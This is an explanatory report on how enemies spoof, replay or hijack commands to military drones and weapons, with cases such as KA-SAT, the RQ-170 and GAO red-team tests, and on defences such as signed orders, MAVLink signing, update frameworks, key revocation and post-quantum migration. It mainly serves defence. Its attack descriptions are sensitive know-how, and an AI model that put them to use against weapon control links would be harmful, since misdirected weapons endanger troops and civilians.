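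UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Russia launched more than 1,900 drones in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026. At that pace it would launch about 25,000 in three months, and 10,000 diversions would be 40 per cent of them. Cascade's and Beskrestnov's claims are therefore roughly consistent if Russia launched drones at the same pace early in the year. If it launched fewer, Cascade's figure implies a higher share than Beskrestnov's.

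There is also no clear upward trend. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024) gives a figure of 50 drones out of 110 in December 2024, or 45 per cent. That figure covers the whole country and Beskrestnov's covers only Kyiv, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, Russia has clearly adapted. Its weapons carry antennas that detect the direction of interference and ignore it, and the number of antenna elements has grown from four to 32 as Cascade countered each version.

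A diverted drone is still armed. Over two days in November 2024, 38 Shaheds strayed into Belarus, whose air force scrambled jets. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's ground forces, told Politico that an intact weapon sent off course does more damage where it lands than the debris of one shot down. Russia has begun programming Shaheds to keep flying from their last reliable position, for example to a point in a city centre.

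Russia also spoofs the navigation of Ukrainian drones. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May, up from three at the start of 2025. The false signals make Ukrainian drones calculate that they are deeper inside Russia than they are, so they turn west. One hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May, and a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia on 19 May. Ukraine's foreign minister says Russia diverts the drones deliberately. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean Russia picked the oil depot, because shifting every drone's position by the same error doesn't steer each one to a chosen target. Lima also sometimes interferes with Ukraine's own drones.

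### Playing back a genuine order

An attacker can also record a real order and transmit it again later, which is called a replay attack. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because a copy of a valid encrypted order is still valid. The attacker can often guess what the order means from what the drones did when they first received it.

An attacker can record a command and replay it to whichever weapons the original addressed. A replayed recall only sends drones home, but a replayed redirect could be worse. If a commander sent drones to a village on Monday and friendly troops captured it on Tuesday, replaying the order on Wednesday would send drones at those troops.

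The clearest suspected case of a replayed command involved a civilian system. Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, somebody set off all 156 tornado sirens in Dallas, which sounded on and off for about an hour and a half. City officials said the culprit had used radio rather than breaking into the city's computers. Radio security specialists suggested that the culprit had recorded and replayed the tones the city sends during its monthly test, but officials did not publish the method.

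An attacker can also mislead a weapon by rebroadcasting navigation signals. During the "battle of the beams" in the Second World War, when Britain and Germany each tried to mislead the other's bombers, British stations picked up German radio beacons and retransmitted them from other places. A few German crews landed at British airfields by mistake. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals, so a delayed copy of a genuine signal gives it a false position. The attacker doesn't need a key to repeat the signal, even if it is encrypted.

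### A key from a captured weapon

Mint reports that Night Watch teams search the wreckage of Russian weapons for new ways to jam them. A team looking for command keys would start with the same wreckage. There seems to be no public account of an armed force recovering a command key from a crashed drone and using it to command other drones.

If a drone checks orders with the same secret key that the ground station uses to mark them as genuine, anyone who can read the drone's memory can issue orders to every weapon that shares the key. A captured ground station is even more useful to an attacker because it is built to issue orders.

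Changing the key more often also reduces the risk. Suppose a whole front shares one key, ten drones a day crash in enemy territory, and the enemy can read the key from one wreck in a hundred. If the force changes the key every week, the enemy has about a 50 per cent chance of obtaining it before the next change (1 − 0.99⁷⁰). Changing it every day cuts the chance to about 10 per cent and leaves the enemy only hours to use it.

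An attacker who steals the key of one drone in a self-coordinating swarm can do harm without sending any orders. The attacker could pose as that drone and report that it had claimed a target, and the other drones might then leave that target alone. The damage would stay within the swarm, but an operator watching it would see drones behaving normally.

Captured keys let an attacker send false messages without breaking the code. In March 1942 German counterintelligence in the occupied Netherlands caught a radio operator working for Britain's Special Operations Executive, which ran sabotage agents, and made him keep transmitting. He left out the agreed security check that would have shown he was free, but London disregarded this warning. For more than a year the Germans exchanged messages with London in captured codes, and they caught over 50 agents who parachuted in.

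### Inside the control network

An intruder who reaches the owner's control computers can send genuine commands instead of forging them. Early on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service. According to *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the network's owner, Viasat, they entered through a badly configured remote-access device and moved to the part of the network that operators use to manage customers' modems. From there they sent genuine management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, and large numbers dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

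Paulus, in the SWP study of military software, describes the attack on Viasat's modems as the hijacking of an update. The security company SentinelOne, which found a program that erased the modems' memory, also suspected that the attackers had delivered it the way updates are delivered. Viasat, however, reported no evidence that they had used its normal update process. The distinction matters because the owner of a fleet could sign and test every update, release it in stages, and still leave the channel for everyday settings and commands open to attackers.

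KA-SAT was a civilian service, and Viasat says its government customers on the same satellite were unaffected. The effects on Ukraine may still have been serious. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a page by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists a Reuters headline citing a Ukrainian official on a "huge loss in communications". It also lists a *Washington Post* report that US officials blamed the Russian military.

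The attack also affected people the attackers had probably not considered. According to Aerospace America, a fifth of the wind turbines that the manufacturer Enercon operated in Germany lost their remote control link. The turbines kept generating electricity, but nobody could adjust them from a distance. An armed drone that lost its link in the same way would keep flying, and nobody could recall it.

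A factory reset would restore the modems that the commands had disabled, but Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March, nearly five weeks after the attack, because replacing a modem was often quicker. A drone unit whose radios failed in this way would have to get a technician or a new radio to every drone. The damage was limited to one section of the network, which a contractor ran for consumer customers. If all the modems had been in a single section, the same commands could have reached government users too.

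### What tests of real weapons have found

Public evidence about weapons comes mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed Pentagon tests in which teams played the attacker, and reported that they routinely found flaws serious enough to threaten a mission. From 2012 to 2017, nearly every major weapon programme that went through such operational tests had at least one of these flaws. The doubts about securing a nuclear recall link were based on this review.

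Two testers got into one weapon system in an hour and took full control of it within a day. Another test team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw and could manipulate the system. This is a military equivalent of the KA-SAT attack, because the weapon would accept an order from a captured terminal as genuine.

The testers also found that crews were poor at noticing intruders. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. Another forced a system to restart, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On a third system, the intrusion alarm went off, but the crew had stopped paying attention because it was always red. Programme offices were also slow to fix flaws. One office had fixed only 1 of the 20 that an earlier test had found.

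These results do not show that an enemy could take over a fleet in battle. The weapons were still in development, when there is time to fix them, and GAO did not name them. One system kept out remote attackers and failed only against people with physical access to it. However, the tests were limited, and the teams used basic to moderate techniques, while a major power could use far more advanced ones. Programme officials dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. They may have been right about particular tests, but that makes it hard to explain a pattern across nearly every programme.

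Progress since then has been uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found more testing during development, but three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. GAO asked the services to write guidance on including these requirements in contracts. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish guidance for the Navy and Marine Corps by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the request.

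GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the latest follow-up, published in July, found that fewer major programmes carried out cybersecurity assessments before key decisions than a year earlier. Among the programmes on a faster track for prototypes, only four of 19 had completed the recommended assessments, or planned to, before moving on to the next stage, compared with three of 12 the year before. Several programmes will test later than the guidance recommends, when flaws cost more to fix. GAO's review covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, so it offers little evidence about cheap attack drones, whose makers work to much shorter deadlines.

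### The captured RQ-170

The most famous claim that an enemy took over a military drone dates from December 2011, when Iran announced that it had captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth reconnaissance aircraft. Iranian television showed one that looked nearly intact. NATO's command in Afghanistan said that operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over the west of the country.

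An unnamed Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iranian specialists had cut the aircraft's control link and fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction and denied that Iran had brought the aircraft down. Sceptics pointed out that military aircraft can use encrypted GPS signals and also have inertial navigation, which tracks their movements without an outside signal.

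The physical evidence fits either a malfunction or the engineer's account. Iran displayed the aircraft with its underside covered, which suggests a rough landing. The engineer attributed this to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the false landing site and the real base. In June 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to mislead a small civilian drone in front of American officials. The demonstration made the Iranian method more believable in principle, but the civilian drone relied on open signals, which are much easier to imitate.

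Even in the Iranian account, the specialists gave the aircraft false positions rather than false commands. The engineer said they had not needed to crack its control signals. If the account is true, Iran misled one unarmed aircraft.

### No known takeover of an armed fleet

There is no publicly confirmed case of an enemy taking command of a whole armed fleet, though spoofers have pushed thousands of drones off course, if the Ukrainian figures are roughly right, and the intruders who attacked KA-SAT commanded tens of thousands of modems. In their 2021 essay *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, Schneier and Tarah Wheeler predicted that enemies would hijack drones in mid-air in future wars. Their evidence was mainly GAO's test results.

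One reason may be that an enemy can usually get what it wants by easier means. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says its systems detected more than 11,500 Russian drones in a year and neutralised about 7,500. It confirmed the results by watching the drones' video, which it also intercepts. A force that can bring down a drone by interfering with its signals gains little from learning to command it, which is much harder.

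Secrecy also helps explain the lack of known cases, and makes it weaker evidence than it looks. An army that had stolen a rival's keys would have good reason to save them for a major battle and keep quiet afterwards. The victim might not know it had been attacked. In the Pentagon test, an intruder shut down a system and its crew thought it was an ordinary crash.

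## How can a weapon tell a real command from a false one?

A weapon can recognise a genuine order if the sender attaches a mark that an enemy cannot produce. The sender calculates the mark from the whole message and a key, so changing one digit of the message makes the mark wrong. The mark alone does not stop an enemy from recording a genuine order and sending it again, so the order also needs an addressee, a number and an expiry time.

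### Building a recall order

Suppose a commander wants to recall a group of drones. If the message is just the word "recall", anybody with a transmitter can send it, as with the Polish railways' stop signal. If the commander's station adds a mark made with a secret key, only somebody who holds the key can write a valid message. An enemy can still record that message and replay it the next day, so the station also numbers its orders, and each drone rejects any order whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted.

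Numbering orders does not stop an enemy from replaying a recorded order to a second group that trusts the same station but has received fewer orders, so the message has to name its addressee. Numbering also does not protect a drone that missed the original because of jamming. If the enemy sent the recording an hour later, that drone would treat it as a new order unless the message included an expiry time that had already passed.

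| Part | Example | Size in bytes | What an enemy could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Recall | 1 | |
| Sender | Control station 12 | 1 | Use one station's key to give orders reserved for another |
| Addressee | Group 4 | 4 | Use the order on other groups |
| Number | 1,087 | 4 | Use the order twice |
| Expiry time | 14:32:30 | 4 | Hold the order back and deliver it late |
| Mark | A digital signature | 64 | Write any order at all |

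The mark has to cover every other part of the message. If it covered only the word "recall", an enemy could copy it onto a message with a new number and a later expiry time. Frankel's missile needed less protection because a destruct code can work only once on each missile.

Different orders should stay valid for different lengths of time. A redirect should expire within seconds, because a late one might send drones at friendly troops. A late recall usually results in one missed attack, and the commander may have to repeat the order for many minutes to get it through jamming. A force could reasonably keep recalls valid for the whole flight.

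### The weapon's checks

When a message arrives, the weapon can check it in this order:

1. Format. It drops messages of the wrong length or with an unknown order, which might otherwise crash its program.
2. Addressee. It drops genuine orders meant for others.
3. Expiry time. This stops an order that an enemy has held back.
4. Number. This stops replay.
5. Mark. It checks the mark with a key it still trusts, which stops forged and altered orders.
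6. Authority. It checks that this sender may give this order. This stops somebody who has stolen a scout unit's key from redirecting an attack.
7. Action. It stores the new number, carries out the order and sends a signed acknowledgement.

The weapon runs the quick checks first because a small flight computer can take several milliseconds to check a signature. A few hundred false messages a second could leave the computer no time to process a real one.

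The weapon must not store an order's number until the order's mark has passed its check. Otherwise an enemy could send a forged order with the highest possible number, and the weapon would refuse every genuine order after it. The stored number also has to survive a restart, or the weapon would again accept recordings of old orders. Gaps in the numbers are harmless, so a drone that missed orders 1,080 to 1,086 should still obey 1,087.

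The expiry check needs a clock that the enemy cannot change. Russia transmits satellite navigation signals with false dates, and a drone that used one of those dates could reject every recall as years out of date. The crew can set the drone's own clock before launch and configure the drone to ignore satellite time in flight. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by well under a second in two hours.

### Who holds the key

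The shortest marks, called tags, are made and checked with the same secret. The station runs the secret and the message through a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length, and sends part of the result with the message as the tag. The drone holds the same secret, repeats the calculation and compares its result with the tag. But a drone that can check a tag can also make one, so a single captured drone exposes every weapon that shares its secret.

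Giving each drone its own secret limits the loss, but a broadcast command then needs a separate tag for every drone.

With digital signatures, the commander keeps a private key that signs orders, and each drone holds a public key that can only check signatures. One signature works for any number of drones, and a captured drone contains nothing that lets the enemy give orders. The enemy could still forge orders by stealing the private key, which a captured ground station may contain.

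TESLA, which Adrian Perrig, Ran Canetti, Doug Tygar and Dawn Song published in 2000, gets a similar result with short tags by revealing each key after a delay. Before a flight, the station picks a random final key, hashes it to get the previous key, and repeats this until it reaches the first. It signs the first key and loads it on every drone. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so a drone can check each new key against an old one but cannot predict the next.

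Suppose the station uses a new key every second and reveals each key two seconds after using it. At 14:00:05 it sends a recall with a tag made from key 5. The drones store the order because they cannot check it yet. At 14:00:07 the station reveals key 5. Each drone hashes it, confirms that the result is key 4, and then checks the tag. The enemy now knows key 5 too, but the drones refuse any message tagged with key 5 that arrives after the key became public. If jamming blocks keys 5 and 6, a drone that receives key 7 can hash it twice to recover key 5.

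A drone flying at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres while it waits for the key to check an order. TESLA also depends on the drone's clock. If that clock is three seconds slow, the drone would accept a forgery made with a key that is already public. If jamming starts after a recall arrives but before its key does, the drone cannot check the recall.

Europe's Galileo satellites use TESLA to authenticate their open navigation signal because a secret key shared by every phone would leak. This makes signals harder to forge but does not stop an enemy from rebroadcasting genuine ones.

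### The cost on a slow link

A large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key for most signatures in use today. The main American replacement, ML-DSA, should resist such a computer, but its signatures are far longer. The table shows how much each method adds to one order for 1,000 drones over a 1,200-bit-per-second link, a rate a radio might fall back to under jamming.

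| Method | Bytes added | Time to send | What one captured drone lets the enemy command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared secret, 6-byte tag | 6 | 0.04 s | All 1,000 drones |
| A secret for each drone | 6,000 | 40 s | That drone |
| TESLA, with a 16-byte key | 22 | 0.15 s, plus the delay | Nothing |
| Elliptic-curve signature | 64 | 0.4 s | Nothing |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 | 16 s | Nothing |
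| ML-DSA, largest version | 4,627 | 31 s | Nothing |

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 450 metres in the 16 seconds that the smallest ML-DSA signature takes to arrive. A long message is also easier to jam. If each byte has a one in 1,000 chance of being lost, and one lost byte invalidates the signature, a 64-byte signature arrives intact 94 per cent of the time and a 2,420-byte one only 9 per cent. Error-correcting codes would help, but they add bytes.

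Giving each drone a separate secret compares better with using signatures when the group is small. Ten drones need 60 bytes of tags, slightly less than one elliptic-curve signature. Up to about 400 drones, separate tags take fewer bytes than the smallest ML-DSA signature. A force with a slow link may therefore do best to run the long calculations on the ground and use short tags in the air.

*Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) describes how a drone and its ground station can identify each other and agree on a new secret key. The scheme uses tiny manufacturing differences in a chip as a fingerprint, which reduces what a captor can read from memory. The exchange takes four messages and 13,696 bits, of which 12,544 are for Kyber, the quantum-resistant key agreement.

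At 1,200 bits a second, the key exchange would take about 11 seconds. The proposal uses the smallest version of Kyber, but American national security systems must use the largest, which would roughly double the time to 22 seconds. These times are calculated from message sizes, and a real radio would take longer because it would have to resend lost data. But the crew needs to run the exchange only once per flight and can do it over a cable before take-off.

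### Message signing in MAVLink

MAVLink is a message format widely used between small drones and their ground stations. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* defines an optional 13-byte addition to each message. One byte identifies the link, six hold a timestamp and six hold the tag. The timestamp counts ten-microsecond steps since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message on a link, so it serves as the order number.

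MAVLink calls its authentication tag a signature, but the sender computes it from a 32-byte secret that the receiver also stores. The tag is the first 48 bits of a hash of that secret and the message. At 20,000 guesses a second, an attacker would need more than 400 years to try all of the roughly 281 trillion possible tags, so the tag is long enough for a live radio link. Theft of the secret is the greater danger, especially if a whole fleet shares it.

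MAVLink protects well against replayed commands if the drone stores the last timestamp. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* calls saving this timestamp in permanent storage critical for security. When a drone has no earlier message from a sender to compare with, it accepts one up to a minute old. The signing field has no expiry time, so a force that wants a redirect to lapse has to write an expiry time into the order.

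Many drones may not use signing at all. PX4, an open-source autopilot program that uses MAVLink, leaves signing off by default and then accepts all messages, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. Signing works only if the setting is on and the drone has a key. MAVLink also lets developers choose to accept some unsigned or wrongly signed messages.

There are practical reasons to leave signing optional. MAVLink software that does not support signing must discard signed messages, so one old component can stop a mixed fleet from switching over. A hobbyist who loses the key could lose the use of the drone. PX4 therefore lets anyone with physical access turn signing off, so signing protects the radio link but not a captured drone. The default does not show how any armed force configures its weapons, but a force that buys cheap drones quickly should check this setting first.

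Signing cannot stop a sender who has the key from sending messages in a harmful order. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) tests a way to prevent this without replacing the autopilot. The method formally specifies the permitted order of messages and checks the traffic against it. The test simulated a 100-waypoint mission on PX4 and on ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot.

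The checks added little memory use and delay in absolute terms, but both increases were large relative to the unprotected system. Both programs ran on one computer, where a message took less than 30 microseconds. A real drone and its ground station are typically 2 to 5 milliseconds apart, so the added delay would matter much less. The experiment included no radio and no jamming.

### Signing software updates

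Software needs stronger protection than a single order, because a forged update lasts longer and can reach the whole fleet. The simplest scheme has one signing key, and whoever steals it can sign anything. The Update Framework, a free design for software makers, starts from the assumption that somebody will eventually steal a key, and divides the work between four roles:

- Root lists the keys that the other roles may use. Its own keys stay offline, in the hands of several people.
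- Targets lists every approved file with its size and fingerprint.
- Snapshot lists the current version of each list, so that an attacker cannot combine old and new ones.
- Timestamp confirms which snapshot is the latest. A server signs it automatically and often, and it soon expires.

An intruder on the distribution server might steal the timestamp key, which the server needs all day. With that key alone, the intruder could hide a new release for a while but could not make a drone install a fake one. Such checks on the customers' computers would have stopped a file planted only on an update server, which is what press reports describe at Quantum Systems.

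The important roles can require approval by several key holders. Suppose any three of five people must sign a release, and a spy has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each person's key. The spy gets three or more keys about once in 100,000 attempts. If each person is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, the force fails to gather three signatures less than 1 per cent of the time. The 1-in-100,000 figure assumes the thefts are independent. If all five keys are on computers in the same network, one intruder may take them all.

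An attacker can also send a drone a genuine old release that has a known flaw. Its signature is still valid, so the drone has to remember the highest version it has seen and refuse anything lower. This rule also prevents the maker from undoing a bad update by sending the previous version again. The maker can instead publish the old code under a higher number. If release 12 crashes, release 13 can contain the code of release 11, and every drone will accept it as new.

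Uptane adapts The Update Framework to road vehicles, which have dozens of small computers and need different software for each model. Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that earlier systems forced a maker to choose between customising updates for each vehicle, which requires keys online, and surviving a break-in, which requires keys offline. Uptane uses two servers:

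- The Image repository holds a list of all approved software, signed with offline keys.
- The Director repository decides which software each vehicle should install, using online keys.

A vehicle that checks both lists installs a file only if it appears on each. An intruder who controls the Director can choose among approved files but cannot add new ones.

A drone fleet could use the same division. Headquarters could keep the approved list offline, while a server near the front decided which drones received the winter camera model. An intruder on that server could still do harm by sending drones an approved model that was wrong for their area. Each drone should therefore check that a file is meant for its hardware and report what it has installed.

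Storing shared secrets on a server makes it harder to recover from a break-in. Uptane's *Best Practices* notes that shared secrets are faster than signatures for checking reports from a vehicle's computers, but if someone breaks into the server, the maker may have to replace the keys in every vehicle. With signatures, the maker can often recover remotely. If a thief steals a targets key, the root key holders sign a new list of trusted keys without it, and each drone switches to that list when it next connects. If the thief has enough root keys to approve a release, the drones have no trustworthy list left, and technicians have to visit each one.

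### Cancelling a lost key

Revocation means telling a fleet to stop trusting a key or a unit. What a force needs to revoke depends on what the lost drone contained. A drone that checks signatures doesn't hold the key that signs commands, so an enemy who captures it still can't forge the commander's orders. But it does hold a key for signing its own reports, and in a swarm an enemy could use that key to falsely claim targets. The other drones need an order to ignore reports signed with that key.

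If a group of drones shares a secret and one drone is lost, the force has to replace that secret on every remaining drone. In a group of 1,024 drones that each also have their own secret, sending a new 16-byte group key with a 6-byte tag separately to each of the other 1,023 takes 22,506 bytes, or two and a half minutes at 1,200 bits a second.

A key tree is much faster. The force pairs the drones and gives each pair a key, then gives each pair of pairs a key, and so on up to one key for the whole group. Each drone stores only the keys of the groups it belongs to. When a drone is captured, the force replaces the ten group keys stored on it and encrypts the new ones with keys that the drone did not have. This takes 19 short messages totaling 418 bytes and less than three seconds.

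A drone that stops responding may have been captured or only jammed. Once a battery-powered attack drone has been gone longer than it can fly, it is on the ground somewhere, and the force should revoke its key. Revoking it does little harm when each drone has its own key, because a drone that turns up later only needs a new one. A drone boat can drift for days, so its owner has to decide without waiting that long, on weaker evidence.

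A drone that misses a revocation message continues to accept the stolen key, and jamming makes this likely when the enemy wants to use the key. Making keys expire quickly limits the damage. Headquarters can issue each ground station a certificate, a signed statement that its public key is valid until a certain time. If the certificate lasts four hours, a captured station can command drones for at most four hours, even if no drone receives the revocation.

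If the station's certificate expired during a flight, the drone would reject its own commander's recall. The station should launch only drones that will land before the certificate expires. A four-hour certificate easily covers a two-hour flight. A boat on a ten-day patrol needs either a ten-day certificate, with ten days of exposure if the key is stolen, or a link for renewing a shorter one. Drones stored for months should download the current list of trusted keys before launch.

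A false revocation may do more damage than a false recall, since a fleet that no longer trusts any station cannot receive orders. Revoking a station should therefore require signatures from several key holders. To save time in an emergency, they can sign the revocation in advance and lock it away, so that an officer only has to transmit it if the station is captured.

Some systems do not allow keys to be changed in flight. PX4 blocks any change to or removal of the signing key while the drone is armed, which here means that its motors are enabled. This stops anyone from disabling the protection in mid-flight, but a force that relies on MAVLink signing has to wait for its drones to land before it can replace a stolen key.

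### Keys that a weapon cannot replace

A weapon usually checks its software with a small program and a public key built in at the factory. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains that firmware-signing methods are often fixed for the life of a system because the part that does the checking is hard to update. A missile in service for thirty years may therefore depend on a key from the year it was designed.

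Advances in code-breaking make such keys weaker every year. RSA, the oldest widely used signature method, is safe as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is the public key. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the computation at about 4,900 days on one graphics chip, worth roughly $414,000. AI coding agents helped Lu speed up a known method. In the same month Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the help of the AI model Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026).

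Few weapons are likely to use 896-bit keys, but 1,024 bits was a common length until NIST, the American standards agency, told federal agencies to stop signing with such keys after 2013. By the standard formula for this factoring method, a 1,024-bit number is about 80 times as hard to factor as RSA-260. That suggests a cost of about $33 million for 39 days on 10,000 chips. The formula is rough and leaves out the extra memory needed, but a major power could afford that sum. A 2,048-bit key is about a billion times harder to break than a 1,024-bit key, so the September results do not threaten it.

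Attacking many old keys together also takes less work than it used to. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported in November that Google DeepMind's agents had found a method that cuts the average work of breaking each further 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30 compared with earlier techniques. Giving each batch of weapons its own 1,024-bit key therefore protects them less than before.

An old built-in key is dangerous because every unit of the weapon contains the public key. Somebody who captured one missile and factored that key could sign software that the whole fleet would accept, without breaking into the maker's network. The attacker would still have to deliver the file, so the owner can reduce the risk by switching off remote updates and loading software only by cable from a guarded computer. If engineers can replace the key, they should do it while the old one is still hard to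 break, because an update signed with a broken key could come from anyone. If the key is in permanent memory, the owner has to replace the chip or retire the weapon. No public list shows which weapons still rely on 1,024-bit keys.

Signing services also need protection. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes an attack on systems that apply a private key to any number they receive, as some software-signing equipment does. For 2,048-bit keys, it cuts the work from about 2¹¹² steps to 2⁹⁰, which is still out of reach, and it needs billions of requests to the signing device. A maker that signs a few releases a month can guard against it by capping the number of requests.

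### The American timetable

The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026), the Pentagon's plan for moving to quantum-resistant methods, lists malware installed on weapons through updates "with forged signatures" as a threat. All the department's systems must support the new methods by the end of 2030 or leave service, and must use them by the end of 2031, unless the department makes an exception. The NSA had already asked makers to prefer quantum-resistant signatures for software from 2025 and to use only those by 2030. From 2027, new national security systems, which include command-and-control and weapons equipment, must be able to support quantum-resistant methods.

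The strategy also restricts the easiest solution for a slow link, which is to load secrets in advance. Except in high-assurance devices, whose keys come from the NSA, it does not accept these secrets as quantum protection and calls for ending their use for that purpose by the end of 2030. Some systems that used them before 2010 are exempt. A cheap American attack drone could still use short tags in flight if its secret were first set up through a quantum-resistant exchange on the ground.

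For firmware, the NSA prefers LMS, a signature method that relies only on hash functions. LMS signatures are roughly a kilobyte, which hardly matters in an update of many megabytes. Each LMS key can make only a limited number of signatures, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice. The NSA therefore wants the signing done in special hardware, with backups that cannot restore a used part of the key. These limits make LMS much better suited to a manufacturer that signs a dozen releases a year than to a commander who signs hundreds of orders a day.

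The case for LMS grew stronger in late November 2026, when Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA and Kyber. The attack has no practical use yet. Three researchers who reviewed it told NPR that the quantum computer it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes the standards specify, the attack needs far more computing power than the best earlier ones, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

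Even so, Anthropic says it is somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), and a weapon built in 2027 may still be in service in 2055. Hash-based signatures do not depend on lattices. One of them, SLH-DSA, a relative of LMS, is unaffected, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*, but the NSA does not approve it for national security systems.

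In the same week, NSA (2026) told buyers to deal first with firmware signatures and the keys built into hardware, and to choose equipment with enough memory and processing power for future methods. This advice is sound for an expensive missile. An attack drone that will fly once, within months of leaving the factory, has less need for a key that lasts thirty years, and its maker could put a new key in the next production batch. The maker's signing key still needs long-term protection because it may cover many batches.

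### What a valid signature leaves unchecked

All these checks establish where a message came from and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the order is wise or the software sound. If a commander swaps two digits of a map reference, the order that sends drones to the wrong village will still have a valid signature, an unused message number and an unexpired time. CrowdStrike's faulty file also came from its real maker and arrived intact. Requiring approval from several key holders can catch such mistakes only if they examine what they sign, because officers who approve whatever the build server produces will also approve a poisoned model.

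## What can go wrong when the command is genuine?

In June 2025, a US Navy test showed that a mistaken message from a weapon's own side can quickly become dangerous, even with an unarmed boat.

### A slip on the dock

The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme that was due to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. Katrina Manson describes it in the book *Project Maven*, in a passage that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces. On 23 June, support vessels were towing drone boats out of a harbour in California. The drone boats' engines were in neutral, and their self-steering software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea.

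Then one of them lurched forward. Its software, made by the defence contractor L3Harris, had gone into autonomous mode, which required it to stay 80 metres away from every other object. The rule makes sense on open water, but a boat on a short tow line cannot keep that distance. That may be why the drone boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain could not take control of it. The towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and the drone boat turned back and sped towards the wreck, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered a vessel into its path while a third crew rescued the towboat's captain, who was not seriously hurt. The accident lasted about three minutes.

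Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the boat's safety lock, which was meant to keep it out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The Navy's first public account, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, blamed "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" without saying whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. Neither account explains what started the autonomous mode once the lock was off. If the boat was otherwise ready to go, one accidental message could remove the only remaining barrier.

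Afterwards engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands of this kind, and made each boat display its mode prominently. Rival companies began to share safety lessons. The button would probably have prevented the accident, and the display would have warned the towboat's captain, but neither lets the person in danger stop the boat. Jet skis have long had a cord that stops the engine when the rider falls off, and a stop control on the towboat would have served the same purpose.

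### Authentic, authorised and correct

The drone boat had no basis for rejecting the operator's message. An order can be authentic and authorised but still wrong, because it does not fit the facts or the commander's intention. Cryptography can establish that an order is authentic, and a carefully written list of permissions can establish that it is authorised. But permission lists often specify who may send an order without specifying when and where. The harbour operator may well have had permission to unlock the boat, but only once it was at sea.

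A weapon can partly check whether an order is correct. For example, it can refuse to unlock inside a harbour, or refuse a redirect to a place outside the area that its crew loaded before launch. If the permitted area is a 10 km square inside a 100 km map square, it covers 1 per cent of the map, so the check catches 99 per cent of random errors in the coordinates. It does not catch an error of one street, and the permitted area takes time to change when the battle moves. A commander who needs a drone 2 km outside the area would first have to send a new boundary, and that order needs checking too.

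### The right code word on the wrong tape

On Saturday 20 February 1971, an operator at the centre that would warn Americans of a nuclear attack put in the wrong tape for the weekly test sent to radio and television stations (Blakemore, 2017, *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near*). Stations received an announcement that the President had directed them to stop normal broadcasting, with the code word "hatefulness".

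Each station held a sealed list of code words. In a recollection published by the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, a Chicago broadcaster describes opening the envelope with shaking hands and finding that the word was correct for that day. The check correctly confirmed that the message came from the warning centre. But only the White House could order such an alert, and the stations could not tell from the code word whether it had. The word was evidently already on the tape, so anyone who loaded the tape also sent a valid code word. A control station that automatically signs whatever its operator selects has the same weakness.

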